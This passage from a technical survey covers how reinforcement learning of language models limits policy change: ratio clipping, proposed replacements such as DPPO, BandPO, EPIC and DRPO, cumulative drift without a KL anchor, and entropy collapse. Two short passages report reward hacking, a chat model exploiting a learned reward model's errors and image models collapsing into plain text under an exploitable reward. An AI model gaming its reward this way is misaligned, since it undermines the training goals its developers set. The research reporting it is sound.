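The sampled token's ratio can also miss a change in the policy completely. Suppose the old policy gives the sampled token a probability of 0.5, and the new policy keeps that probability but moves the other 0.5 from one unsampled token to another. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, although the distance between the policies is 0.5. Sampling more responses helps little, because long responses to the same problem soon differ, and after that most prefixes occur only once in a batch.

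Fixed ratio limits also suit both rare and likely tokens poorly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *BandPO* that the room a token has to rise is proportional to its old probability. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token at 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before the clip acts. Letting it gain 0.4 would take an upper limit of about 6, which would never constrain a token at 0.8, since its probability can rise by at most 0.2.

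Rare tokens are sampled often enough for this to matter. Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8 per cent of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues found that, in a 4-billion-parameter model after 50 training steps, the 50 tokens clipped most often in correct responses included "Wait", "Next", "Since", digits and mathematical symbols. They read this as evidence that the clip obstructs reasoning, but the list also includes "the" and "in", so it partly reflects which tokens are common.

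A second experiment by the same team is more convincing. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice, once with *DAPO*'s limits and once with both limits removed for tokens to which the old policy had given a probability below 0.1. Rewards rose substantially faster in the second run, so limiting changes to rare tokens slowed learning, at least in that model.

### Does a step limit matter at all?

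Because the clip has these faults and the learning rate is typically only one millionth, developers might do as well with no limit on each step. Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could solve all of the problems before training, so a stable method should bring training accuracy close to 100 per cent. In each rollout step, the model wrote 8 responses to each of 64 problems, and the optimiser made four gradient updates. The team used a low-precision number format to expose numerical weaknesses.

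Two of the methods kept every token's gradient. One weighted each gradient by the full ratio, while the other, CISPO, capped that weight at 3. With both methods, the probabilities from the program that generates responses and the program that computes gradients moved further apart during training, and performance eventually collapsed. Methods that limited the divergence at each position kept this mismatch low and reached nearly perfect rewards.

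The team concluded that stable training needs a trust region even at very low learning rates. Yao and colleagues, who include four members of that team, later tested a method without any limit on policy change in six settings. Accuracy fell in three of them, from 0.25 to 0.17 with a 4-billion-parameter model, but the method did very well in some of the others. The need for a limit thus depends on the model and the numerical set-up.

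**Which policy to measure from.** In the same test, Qi and colleagues found that the usual remedy for the mismatch between the two programs, recomputing the old policy's probabilities with the training program, can do harm. MiniRL, which applies *DAPO*'s clip limits to ratios based on recomputed probabilities, collapsed like the methods without a limit. One of their stable methods also collapsed when they switched it to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else. A likely explanation is that the recomputed ratios leave out the mismatch. The responses came from the generating program, so a limit measured from anything else can leave the current policy further from its data than the ratios suggest. Measuring from the generating program also saves the recomputation, which they put at about 25 per cent of training cost.

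To find out what caused the collapse, the team started with the method that had no limit and added the smallest restriction that would stabilise it. They switched off a token's gradient only if the token was in a wrong response and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but it no longer did so when they raised the threshold to 0.8 or measured the fall from recomputed probabilities. The updates that crossed the 0.5 threshold never made up more than 0.5 per cent of the total, and rewards became more erratic as their share grew. The team suggests that lowering the probability of a token that is likely under the model may damage the model's knowledge.

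This finding supports a limit on how far likely tokens can fall, but it is not evidence against ratio clipping. A token whose probability has dropped by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, below the usual lower limit of 0.8. An ordinary clip would therefore switch off the gradient of every one of these tokens, provided that it computed the ratio against the probabilities from the program that generated them. The methods that the team says collapse either have no limit or measure from recomputed probabilities.

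### Limiting the probability moved

Qi and colleagues propose to keep the clip's structure and replace the quantity it checks. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), uses this mask:

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat A>0,\ r_t>1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A<0,\ r_t<1 \text{ and } D_t>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the divergence between the current and old policies at that position, and $\delta$ is the limit. Like the ratio clip, the mask excludes only tokens that the reward is pushing further from the old policy.

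Computing $D_t$ over the whole vocabulary would take too much memory, so the team offers two approximations. The *binary* version treats the vocabulary as two items, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}|$. The *top-K* version tracks the old policy's 20 most likely tokens as well as the sampled one. In one of the team's runs, the top 20 tokens held 99.4 per cent of the probability at the start and 99.9 per cent after 100 steps, so this version leaves out little of the probability.

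The table shows how the different limits apply to the two movements discussed above, assuming the fall occurs in a wrong response and the rise in a right one.

| Limit | Fall from 0.99 to 0.80 | Rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | gradient on (0.81) | gradient off (100) |
| Binary distance, δ = 0.15 | gradient off (0.19) | gradient on (0.0099) |
| Binary distance, δ = 0.2 | gradient on (0.19) | gradient on (0.0099) |
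| Binary KL divergence, δ = 0.05 | gradient off (0.18 nats) | gradient on (0.009 nats) |

The binary version measures the sampled token's movement on a better scale, but it still misses any movement among the other tokens. In the example where half the probability moves between two unsampled tokens, the binary distance is zero, while the top-K version would detect the movement. But the two versions performed about equally well in a comparison on a 30-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the choice of scale matters more in practice than movement among the unsampled tokens.

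The team also compared DPPO with GRPO using clip-higher in five larger experiments, on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and about 13,000 mathematics problems. DPPO learned faster and finished with better scores in all five. The ratio clip led to a collapse in one, which started from a model already trained to reason. In these experiments both methods measured policy change from the generating program's probabilities, so the results are evidence against the ratio clip.

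The experiments give less evidence about which of the ratio's two faults is responsible. In four of the five, the distance version of DPPO used a limit of 0.2. The ratio clip stops a token from falling further once it has lost a fifth of its old probability, which is never more than 0.2. At that setting, DPPO is therefore no stricter than the clip on any falling token, and it is stricter on rising tokens only if their probability started between about 0.74 and 0.8. Its advantage must come mostly from leaving rare tokens unclipped, not from catching large movements that the clip misses.

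### Three other replacements

**Limits that depend on the token's probability.** *BandPO* keeps the clip and calculates new limits for each token. It starts from the set of all distributions within a chosen divergence $\delta$ of the old policy at that position, and finds the highest and lowest probability that any of them gives to the sampled token. Dividing by the old probability $p$ turns these into ratio limits. The calculation is manageable because the extreme distribution always scales the other tokens by a common factor, which leaves one equation in one unknown. For total variation distance, the limits are

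$$1-\frac{\delta}{p}\quad\text{and}\quad 1+\frac{\delta}{p}$$

except where they would imply a probability below 0 or above 1. This is the same rule as DPPO's binary distance, reached from another direction.

In its experiments, *BandPO* uses KL divergence with $\delta=0.05$. A token at 0.99 can then fall to about 0.92 before its gradient switches off, compared with 0.79 under the usual clip, while a token at 0.0001 can rise to about 0.05. The paper trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over three mathematics competitions:

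| Model | GRPO | GRPO with clip-higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

The paper also tests whether the tighter limits on likely tokens contribute to this. Loosening them to match clip-higher, while keeping the wide limits for rare tokens, lowered the average by 0.2 to 1.5 points. So likely tokens seem to benefit modestly from a tighter limit than the ratio clip sets.

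**Limits on the preceding text.** *EPIC* addresses another change that the clip misses. A token's ratio compares its probability under two policies given the same preceding text, but it leaves out how much the probability of producing that text has changed. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, every ratio is well within the clip range, yet the current policy is about 21,000 times as likely as the old one to write the whole passage.

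The method multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to position $t$ to get a *prefix ratio*, $R_t$, and limits $R_t-1-\ln R_t$. The average of this quantity under the old policy equals the KL divergence between the two policies over passages of $t$ tokens. The limit grows in proportion to $t$, and it is looser for passages whose tokens had low probability under the old policy. With the paper's settings and a geometric mean token probability of 0.8, a passage of 1,000 tokens can become about five times as likely, or fall to about a quarter of its old probability, before the clip acts.

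The tests used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and eight gradient updates per batch, so the data was relatively stale by the last update. Averaged over three runs and four mathematics competitions, *EPIC* scored 39.3, compared with 35.5 for *DAPO*, 32.8 for GSPO and 28.7 for GRPO. Each score comes from the method's best checkpoint, selected on the same 130 competition problems used for scoring, so all of these figures are somewhat inflated.

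**A penalty instead of a switch.** DPPO and *BandPO* switch a gradient off at the limit and do nothing to reverse a movement that has gone too far. Yao and colleagues replace the switch with a penalty that grows with the square of the movement. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the gradient of a token that is moving away from the old policy by

$$w_t=1-\frac{|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}$$

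With $\delta=0.2$, a token in a correct response gets half its normal push if its probability has risen by 0.1. At 0.2 it gets none, and at 0.3 the gradient pushes it back down at half strength. When the update moves a token back towards the old policy, the sign in the multiplier changes to a plus and the push becomes stronger. This resembles rollback but uses the change in probability instead of the ratio. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the multiplier stays bounded even for very rare tokens.

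DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method in all six of the team's settings. To find the source of the gain, the team applied the penalty only to tokens already past DPPO's limit. This variant did about as well as the full method, so pushing tokens back once they pass the limit appears to matter more than the gradual weakening before it. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties did worse. The team attributes this to their gradients, which again depend on the ratio or switch abruptly.

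None of these replacements is standard yet. According to *EPIC*, the large models released in 2026 differ even on the older question of whether to clip by token, as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 do, or by whole response, as Ling-2.6 does.

### The same starting point

All four methods measure movement from the policy that generated the data. DPPO compares the current policy with the probabilities recorded during sampling. *BandPO* centres its set of permitted distributions on the old policy, and DRPO pushes token probabilities back towards it. *EPIC* accumulates change over the tokens of one response, but not over successive rollout steps, because it copies the current policy at the start of each round and measures from that copy.

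A better step limit therefore doesn't do what the KL penalty does. *BandPO*'s objective still includes a separate penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and every method in *EPIC*'s experiments had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. Its reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, an independent test of chat responses. The team took this as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

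## Why bounded steps do not bound total drift

The clip and its proposed replacements limit how far the policy moves from the snapshot that generated the latest responses. A run uses hundreds of these snapshots, each taken where the previous stage of training ended. Limiting each stage therefore does not by itself limit the policy's *drift*, which is its total difference from the model that training started from.

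### The centre moves with the policy

At each rollout step, the third line of the algorithm in *DAPO* copies the current policy into the old policy, which centres the clip range on the policy as it stands at that step. The algorithm keeps no copy of the starting model, so from the second rollout step onward that model's probabilities do not appear in the objective.

With an upper ratio limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.30 can reach 0.36 in the first rollout step, 0.432 in the second and 0.518 in the third. No ratio has exceeded 1.2, but the token is now 1.73 times as likely as it was at the start, and the clip does not move it back toward 0.30.

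The clip restricts how far the policy can move in each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy pushes the policy back towards the reference for as long as the two differ, however many steps the policy took to get there. A *drift anchor* is anything in training that pulls the policy towards a fixed earlier policy or caps its distance from one. Recipes that drop the KL penalty and keep the clip restrict each step but have no drift anchor.

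### How ratios compound

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi_k$ the policy after $k$ rollout steps. For one token after a given text, the total change is the product of the changes at each step:

$$\frac{\pi_K}{\pi_0}=\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}\cdots\frac{\pi_K}{\pi_{K-1}}\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon)^K$$

*DAPO* uses a token with probability 0.01 to show how tight the usual clip is, since with $\varepsilon=0.2$ the probability can rise only to 0.012 in one rollout step. Over a run, the same limit is loose because the increases compound. Reaching 0.9 takes a 90-fold increase, which is possible in 25 rollout steps, since $\ln 90/\ln 1.2$ is 24.7. A token with probability 0.000001 can reach 0.5 in 72 steps.

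These figures use only the token's own upper limit. If the lower limit also holds for all the other tokens, their combined probability can shrink by at most a fifth per step. The first climb then slows near the end and takes 29 steps. The second still takes 72, because the lower limit matters only once the token's probability is above 0.5. A token's probability can fall about as fast, dropping from 0.9 to below 0.01 in 27 steps under both limits.

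The numbers 25 and 72 describe what the clip permits and are not forecasts. The calculations assume that the limit holds exactly and that the token reaches it every time, but ratios can pass the limit, as the previous sections explained, and most tokens move much less than it permits. A token with a probability of one in a million would also hardly ever appear among 16 responses to a problem, so its early rise would have to come from updates on similar text elsewhere.

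The exponent $K$ counts rollout steps, because the centre moves once per rollout step. Training charts often show gradient updates instead, so "thousands of steps" can mean very different amounts of compounding. At *DAPO*'s 16 updates per rollout step, 300 rollout steps contain 4,800 gradient updates, and the 25 rollout steps in the first example contain 400. Zhu and colleagues used DAPO's method with four updates per rollout step, so 300 of their rollout steps contain 1,200. After 300 rollout steps, the limit on growth is $1.2^{300}$, or about $6\times10^{23}$. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules out almost nothing.

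Smaller steps do not make the clip a limit on total drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified version of training in which the policy chooses among a few right and wrong options. As the learning rate shrinks, every ratio approaches 1 and the clip becomes inactive, so to a first approximation the policy follows the same path as it would without the clip. It needs more steps to cover the same distance, but it can do so without any tokens being clipped.

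### Adding up total variation

The total variation distance between the first and last policies can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive policies. With both clipping limits at 0.2, the ideal case allows a distance of at most 0.10 per rollout step at each position, so the total after $K$ steps is at most $0.10K$. After ten steps this bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two policies, so it no longer restricts the last policy. In *DAPO*, this happens before the 20-step learning-rate warm-up ends.

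The simple sum is somewhat too pessimistic. A step of 0.10 is possible only when the rising tokens hold exactly half the probability, and after such a step they hold more than half. Applying both limits exactly at every step gives the last column of this table:

| Rollout steps | Gradient updates, at 16 per step | Sum of the one-step limits | Largest distance the limits allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
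| 10 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 320 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 480 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The more careful calculation therefore delays the problem by only a few dozen steps.

### Adding up KL divergence

KL divergences do not add up like this. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like the square of a length, as an expansion given by Zhu and colleagues shows:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F(\theta)\,\Delta+O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

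Here $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, and $F$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the policy responds to a change in each direction. Doubling $\Delta$ makes the divergence about four times as large.

Suppose each of $N$ rollout steps moves the policy by a divergence of $\delta$. If all the steps point in the same direction, the total change is $N$ times as long as one step, and the total divergence is about $N^2\delta$. If the steps point in random directions, they largely cancel, as in a random walk, and the total divergence is about $N\delta$.

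Suppose training takes $N=300$ steps, each with a divergence of $\delta=0.0001$ nats per token. That is 1/200 of the 0.02 nats that the ideal clip range allows, and about the same as moving the probability of one token in a two-token choice from 0.500 to 0.507. The total divergence is 0.03 nats per token if the steps go in random directions, and 9 nats, or 300 times as much, if they all go in the same direction.

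The 9-nat figure is outside the range where the approximation works. The approximation drops a cubic term and treats $F$ as constant, and both simplifications fail once the policy has moved far. For example, if two tokens start with a probability of 0.5 each, about 110 aligned steps make one of them almost certain. The true divergence from the start is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for this choice, but $N^2\delta$ gives 1.2. An average of 9 nats would mean that a typical token in the new policy's responses had a starting probability of about one in 8,000 or less. The approximation is more reliable after 30 steps, when it gives 0.09 nats for aligned steps and 0.003 for random ones.

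### Which way the steps point

Real training steps seem to point partly in the same direction. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how individual weights and token probabilities changed over whole runs and fitted a straight line to each path. In each of 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the line typically explained more than 70 per cent of the variation. In one run, the log probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily on a fixed set of texts, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell.

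The fit alone is not conclusive, because a straight line can also fit a random walk fairly well. However, the team extended the lines to predict later versions of the model, and the predicted models performed almost as well as models that had gone through the extra training. Extending a line fitted to a random walk would not predict later models this well. The team attributes the result to noise in the updates mostly cancelling over many steps, which leaves a steady push towards patterns that are common in successful responses.

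Even a weak direction shared across steps can produce most of the drift in a long run. Suppose a tenth of each step's length lies along a shared direction and the rest is random. The shared part accounts for only 1 per cent of each step's KL divergence, but after 300 steps with $\delta=0.0001$ it contributes 0.09 nats, compared with 0.03 from the random part. This fits the steady rise in divergence that Zhu and colleagues saw in a DAPO run without a KL penalty.

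### A speed limit that tightens

A limit on single steps can bound total drift if it tightens fast enough. *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (Kim, Lan and Montreuil, 2026) studies two agents that build linked networks, such as hydrogen filling stations and the plants that supply them. It proves that, over rounds in which the clip isn't active, no single bound on the summed KL divergence of clipped training holds for every number of rounds.

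Their alternative penalises the KL divergence from the previous policy, with a weight that grows as $(k+1)^{3/2}$, where $k$ is the number of completed rounds. This makes the bound on each round's divergence shrink as $1/(k+1)^3$, so the sum of the bounds over infinitely many rounds is only about 1.2 times the first bound. In tests of up to 1,000 rounds on a 100-node network, the summed divergence levelled off with this type of update and kept growing with the clip, though the amounts varied widely between runs.

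The centre of this penalty moves just as the clip's does, so the bound comes entirely from the shrinking steps. *DAPO* has no equivalent mechanism for shrinking its steps, because its clip limits stay fixed and its learning rate is constant after the warm-up. Kim and colleagues prove their bound only for an idealised version of the update they tested. A limit that keeps tightening also hinders learning, because it allows the policy to change less and less.

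### What a fixed anchor guarantees

A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy bounds the total in a different way, by changing which policy is best. Take one problem and treat each complete response $y$ as a single choice with reward $R(y)$. The objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Because $R(y)=\beta\ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the KL term:

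$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this standard result implies when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (*DAPO*'s rewards of +1 and −1 double the gap, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.)

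With such a reward, $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so a correct solution that is three times as likely as another under the reference policy is still three times as likely under $\pi^*$. Accuracy can still rise a great deal under the penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the log odds of a correct answer rise by exactly $1/\beta$. At *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, the odds are multiplied by $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, so $\pi^*$ almost always solves even a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten.

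The drift nevertheless has a ceiling. If the reference policy solves the problem with probability $p$ and $\pi^*$ solves it with probability $q$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ <\ -\ln p$$

The ceiling is 2.3 nats at $p=0.1$ and 4.6 nats at $p=0.01$. It applies to the whole response and the whole run, for any positive $\beta$. By comparison, the ideal clip range allows about 200 nats over a 10,000-token response in a single rollout step.

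Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a fixed reference policy and no clipping, as a series of rounds that each reach their exact optimum. After every round, the policy is still the reference policy reweighted by the reward. The previous round's policy affects only the strength of the reweighting, through its success rate. The divergence from the reference policy therefore stays below $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the reference policy's success rate, regardless of the number of rounds.

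This weakens *DAPO*'s argument that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a reasoning model can end up far from its starting point. In principle, a model can become reliable without moving far. If the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which is the starting model restricted to its correct responses, has a KL divergence from it of only 6.9 nats over the whole response. But to match $\pi^*$, a network would have to predict at every token which continuations are likely to end in a right answer. Dymetman notes that for some models and checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can match $\pi^*$. A real network may therefore have to move further than $\pi^*$ does.

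### Equal scores without an anchor

At $\beta=0$, only the average reward counts, and every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score. Dymetman points out that this includes a policy that has kept all the starting model's ways of solving a problem and one that has memorised a single solution. For any always-correct policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\ln p+D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)$$

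The first term is the smallest divergence that perfect accuracy requires. The second is extra drift from favouring some correct responses over others, which doesn't increase the reward and, without a KL penalty, doesn't lower the objective. This extra drift can be very large. Suppose the starting model gives the tokens of one correct 1,000-token solution a geometric mean probability of 0.8. A policy that always writes that solution has a divergence of 223 nats from the starting model, although perfect accuracy requires only 2.3 nats when $p=0.1$.

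Which of these policies a run reaches depends on its training path, including which solutions happen to come up early. Once all 16 responses to a problem are right, their advantages are zero, and *DAPO* drops the problem from the batch. From then on, the policy's answers to that problem change only through updates on other problems, and no term in the objective restores the solutions the policy has lost.

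Experiments with image generators show that two policies can earn the same reward and still behave very differently. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for images. In one task, the reward measured whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement. The model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty. ImageReward, a measure of human preference that was not part of the reward, rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty but fell to 0.44 without it.

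### When the reference moves as well

The effect of a moving centre can be calculated exactly in an idealised case. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, considers a KL penalty whose reference policy is replaced by the current policy each time training reaches the optimum. After $m$ replacements,

$$\pi_m(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{(m+1)\,R(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Replacing the reference policy with the current policy $m$ times has the same effect as reducing the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/(m+1)$, even though each phase still uses $\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and a problem that the starting model solves 10 per cent of the time, the success rate reaches 23 per cent with a fixed reference policy and 94 per cent after four replacements. *DAPO* replaces its old policy at every rollout step, so any limit on change measured from that policy weakens in the same way.

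Zhang's result also shows that replacing the centre removes the guarantee but doesn't by itself make the policy drift far. As $m$ grows, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct responses, which is only $-\ln p$ away.

Large drift requires something else, and errors in the steps can supply it. Each real update relies on a small sample of responses, and the shared weights spread its effects to other text. Suppose phase $k$ also changes the log probability of each response by an unintended amount $e_k(y)$. A moving centre treats the result as the new starting point, so the errors stay in the policy and add up:

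$$\ln\pi_m(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)+\frac{(m+1)\,R(y)}{\beta}+\sum_{k=0}^{m}e_k(y)+\text{constant}$$

If the errors are small and random, their contribution to the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of phases, but if they all shift the policy in the same direction, it grows with the square of that number. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy counteracts old errors as well as new ones, so they do not accumulate without limit.

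Image-generation experiments by Zhu, Wang and colleagues fit this account. Their reference model gradually followed the current one. When it followed quickly, training converged sooner, but the KL divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. With a reward for legible text, the images collapsed into plain words on flat backgrounds. The team added a second KL penalty, measured from the fixed pretrained model, to control the long-run drift. But their reward was easy to exploit, so the failure may be less severe where an exact checker scores the answers.

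### Limits of a fixed anchor

A fixed anchor with a small $\beta$ may be too weak to matter. Dymetman shows that, between two always-correct policies, the objective differs only by $\beta$ times the difference in their KL divergence. The single-solution policy in the earlier example has a KL divergence about 221 nats higher than necessary. At $\beta=0.04$, this excess lowers the objective by 8.8, far more than the maximum reward of 1. At *DeepSeek-R1*'s $\beta$ of 0.001, it lowers the objective by only 0.22, so an accuracy gain of more than 22 percentage points would outweigh it.

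In the earlier example of "wait", the pull of GRPO's penalty on the token was tiny next to a typical advantage. The penalty also never pushes a token down by more than $\beta$ each time the policy samples it, however far the token has risen above its reference probability.

A real network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$, in which case the ceiling of $-\ln p$ no longer applies. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model sees only the middle token when choosing the last. About 35 per cent of the starting model's sequences are correct. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained model put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta=0.1$, it put 97 per cent on just one of them, although nine sequences were correct. Dymetman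 reports that collapse can occur at small $\beta$ even when the model can represent the ideal policy, because the strong early push towards correct answers sends training down a narrow path.

Another weakness of the KL penalty is that it is computed only on the training problems. Mroueh defines it as an average over those problems and over the responses that the current policy writes. If all the problems are mathematical, the penalty never measures changes in how the model writes letters or translates, and it limits those changes only indirectly, through the shared weights.

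Even on the training problems, the KL penalty is small when a behaviour disappears. If the reference policy checks its answer in 10 per cent of responses and the trained policy never does, but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105 nats for the whole response. At $\beta=0.001$, that lowers the objective by about 0.0001.

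## Raising the upper limit to prevent entropy collapse

During reinforcement learning, a policy's responses to the same problem tend to grow more alike. *DAPO* raised the clip's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to counter this. The wider range also lets the policy change more in each rollout step, and the method has no KL penalty to limit how far it drifts from the initial model.

### Entropy and its collapse

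Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. At one position in a response, it is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

If "so" and "wait" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.056. Training charts usually show the average entropy over all positions in the sampled responses.

In the first runs that *DAPO* describes, which used GRPO with equal upper and lower clip limits, entropy fell quickly and the responses to some problems became nearly identical. This *entropy collapse* stalls training because GRPO learns only from problems on which the responses earn different rewards, and because a policy that no longer samples alternatives cannot be trained toward the better ones.

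Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that GRPO removed nearly 90 per cent of a policy's entropy over a run. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They attribute the fall to a pretrained model's likely choices being right more often than its unlikely ones. Rewarding a token that is already likely sharpens the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one flattens it, and penalties have the opposite effects. On balance the rewards therefore sharpen the policy, so some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning.

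The amount of entropy lost depends on the algorithm, though. In the same experiments, RLOO, which makes one update per batch of responses, lost considerably less entropy than GRPO. The team attributes the difference to GRPO's repeated updates on the same batch, which amplify the sharpening.

### DAPO's diagnosis and remedy

*DAPO* attributes entropy collapse partly to the clip's upper limit. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one rollout step, while the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, above the maximum possible probability of 1. The clip therefore slows the growth of rare alternatives but lets likely tokens become almost certain. Consistent with this, the tokens that hit the upper limit during training had an average probability below 0.2.

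The remedy, clip-higher, raises only the upper limit. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero, which would shrink the range of responses the policy can produce. After the change, entropy no longer collapsed and responses became more varied. In later runs, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better scores, although very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition, according to the paper.

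The effect on scores was modest. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each:

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + drop problems with all responses right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 2 points means solving a little over half a problem more on average, across 32 attempts at each. The measured gains also depend on the order in which the techniques were added. The last one added needs problems on which the responses differ, so part of its 8-point gain may depend on the variety that clip-higher preserves.

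Other teams have found gains of a similar size or larger. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several clipping rules on four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained without a KL penalty. *DAPO*'s rule beat GRPO's by 1.0 to 2.1 points on average over seven mathematics competitions.

The strongest evidence for raising the upper limit comes from programming. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems chosen to resemble its test tasks. They left out the KL penalty because the model had to do well only on those tasks. With an upper limit of 1.2, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy on Codeforces problems stayed poor. With higher limits, entropy rose and accuracy improved greatly, and in early tests 1.32 did significantly better than 1.28. They also tried returning to 1.2 for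 a final stage of training to bring entropy back down, which helped slightly in mathematics but not in general.

### What 1.28 does to the step limit

The table compares the two settings in the ideal case, where no ratio leaves the clip range.

| Quantity | Limits 0.8 and 1.2 | Limits 0.8 and 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in a token's log probability per rollout step | 0.182 | 0.247 |
| Largest fall in a token's log probability per rollout step | 0.223 | 0.223 |
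| Largest total variation distance at one position | 0.10 | 0.117 |
| Rollout steps from 0.01 to 0.9, token's own limit only | 25 | 19 |
| Rollout steps from 0.01 to 0.9, lower limit applied to the other tokens too | 29 | 24 |
| Probability after one largest rise and one largest fall, relative to the start | 0.96 | 1.024 |

Clip-higher therefore loosens the limit on a single step only slightly, and it shortens the fastest climb by about a fifth or a quarter.

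The last row points to a downward bias in the usual clip. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a fall of a fifth outweighs a rise of a fifth, so a token that alternates between the largest rise and the largest fall drops to 66 per cent of its starting probability after ten such pairs. With an upper limit of 1.28, it would instead grow to 127 per cent. The two movements would cancel exactly at an upper limit of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so *DAPO*'s setting replaces the downward bias with a small upward one. Most tokens never come near either limit, so these figures indicate the direction of the bias but little about its size in practice.

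The ideal clip also limits how fast entropy can change. Petrenko and colleagues prove that

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H(\pi_{\text{old}})\ \le\ H(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

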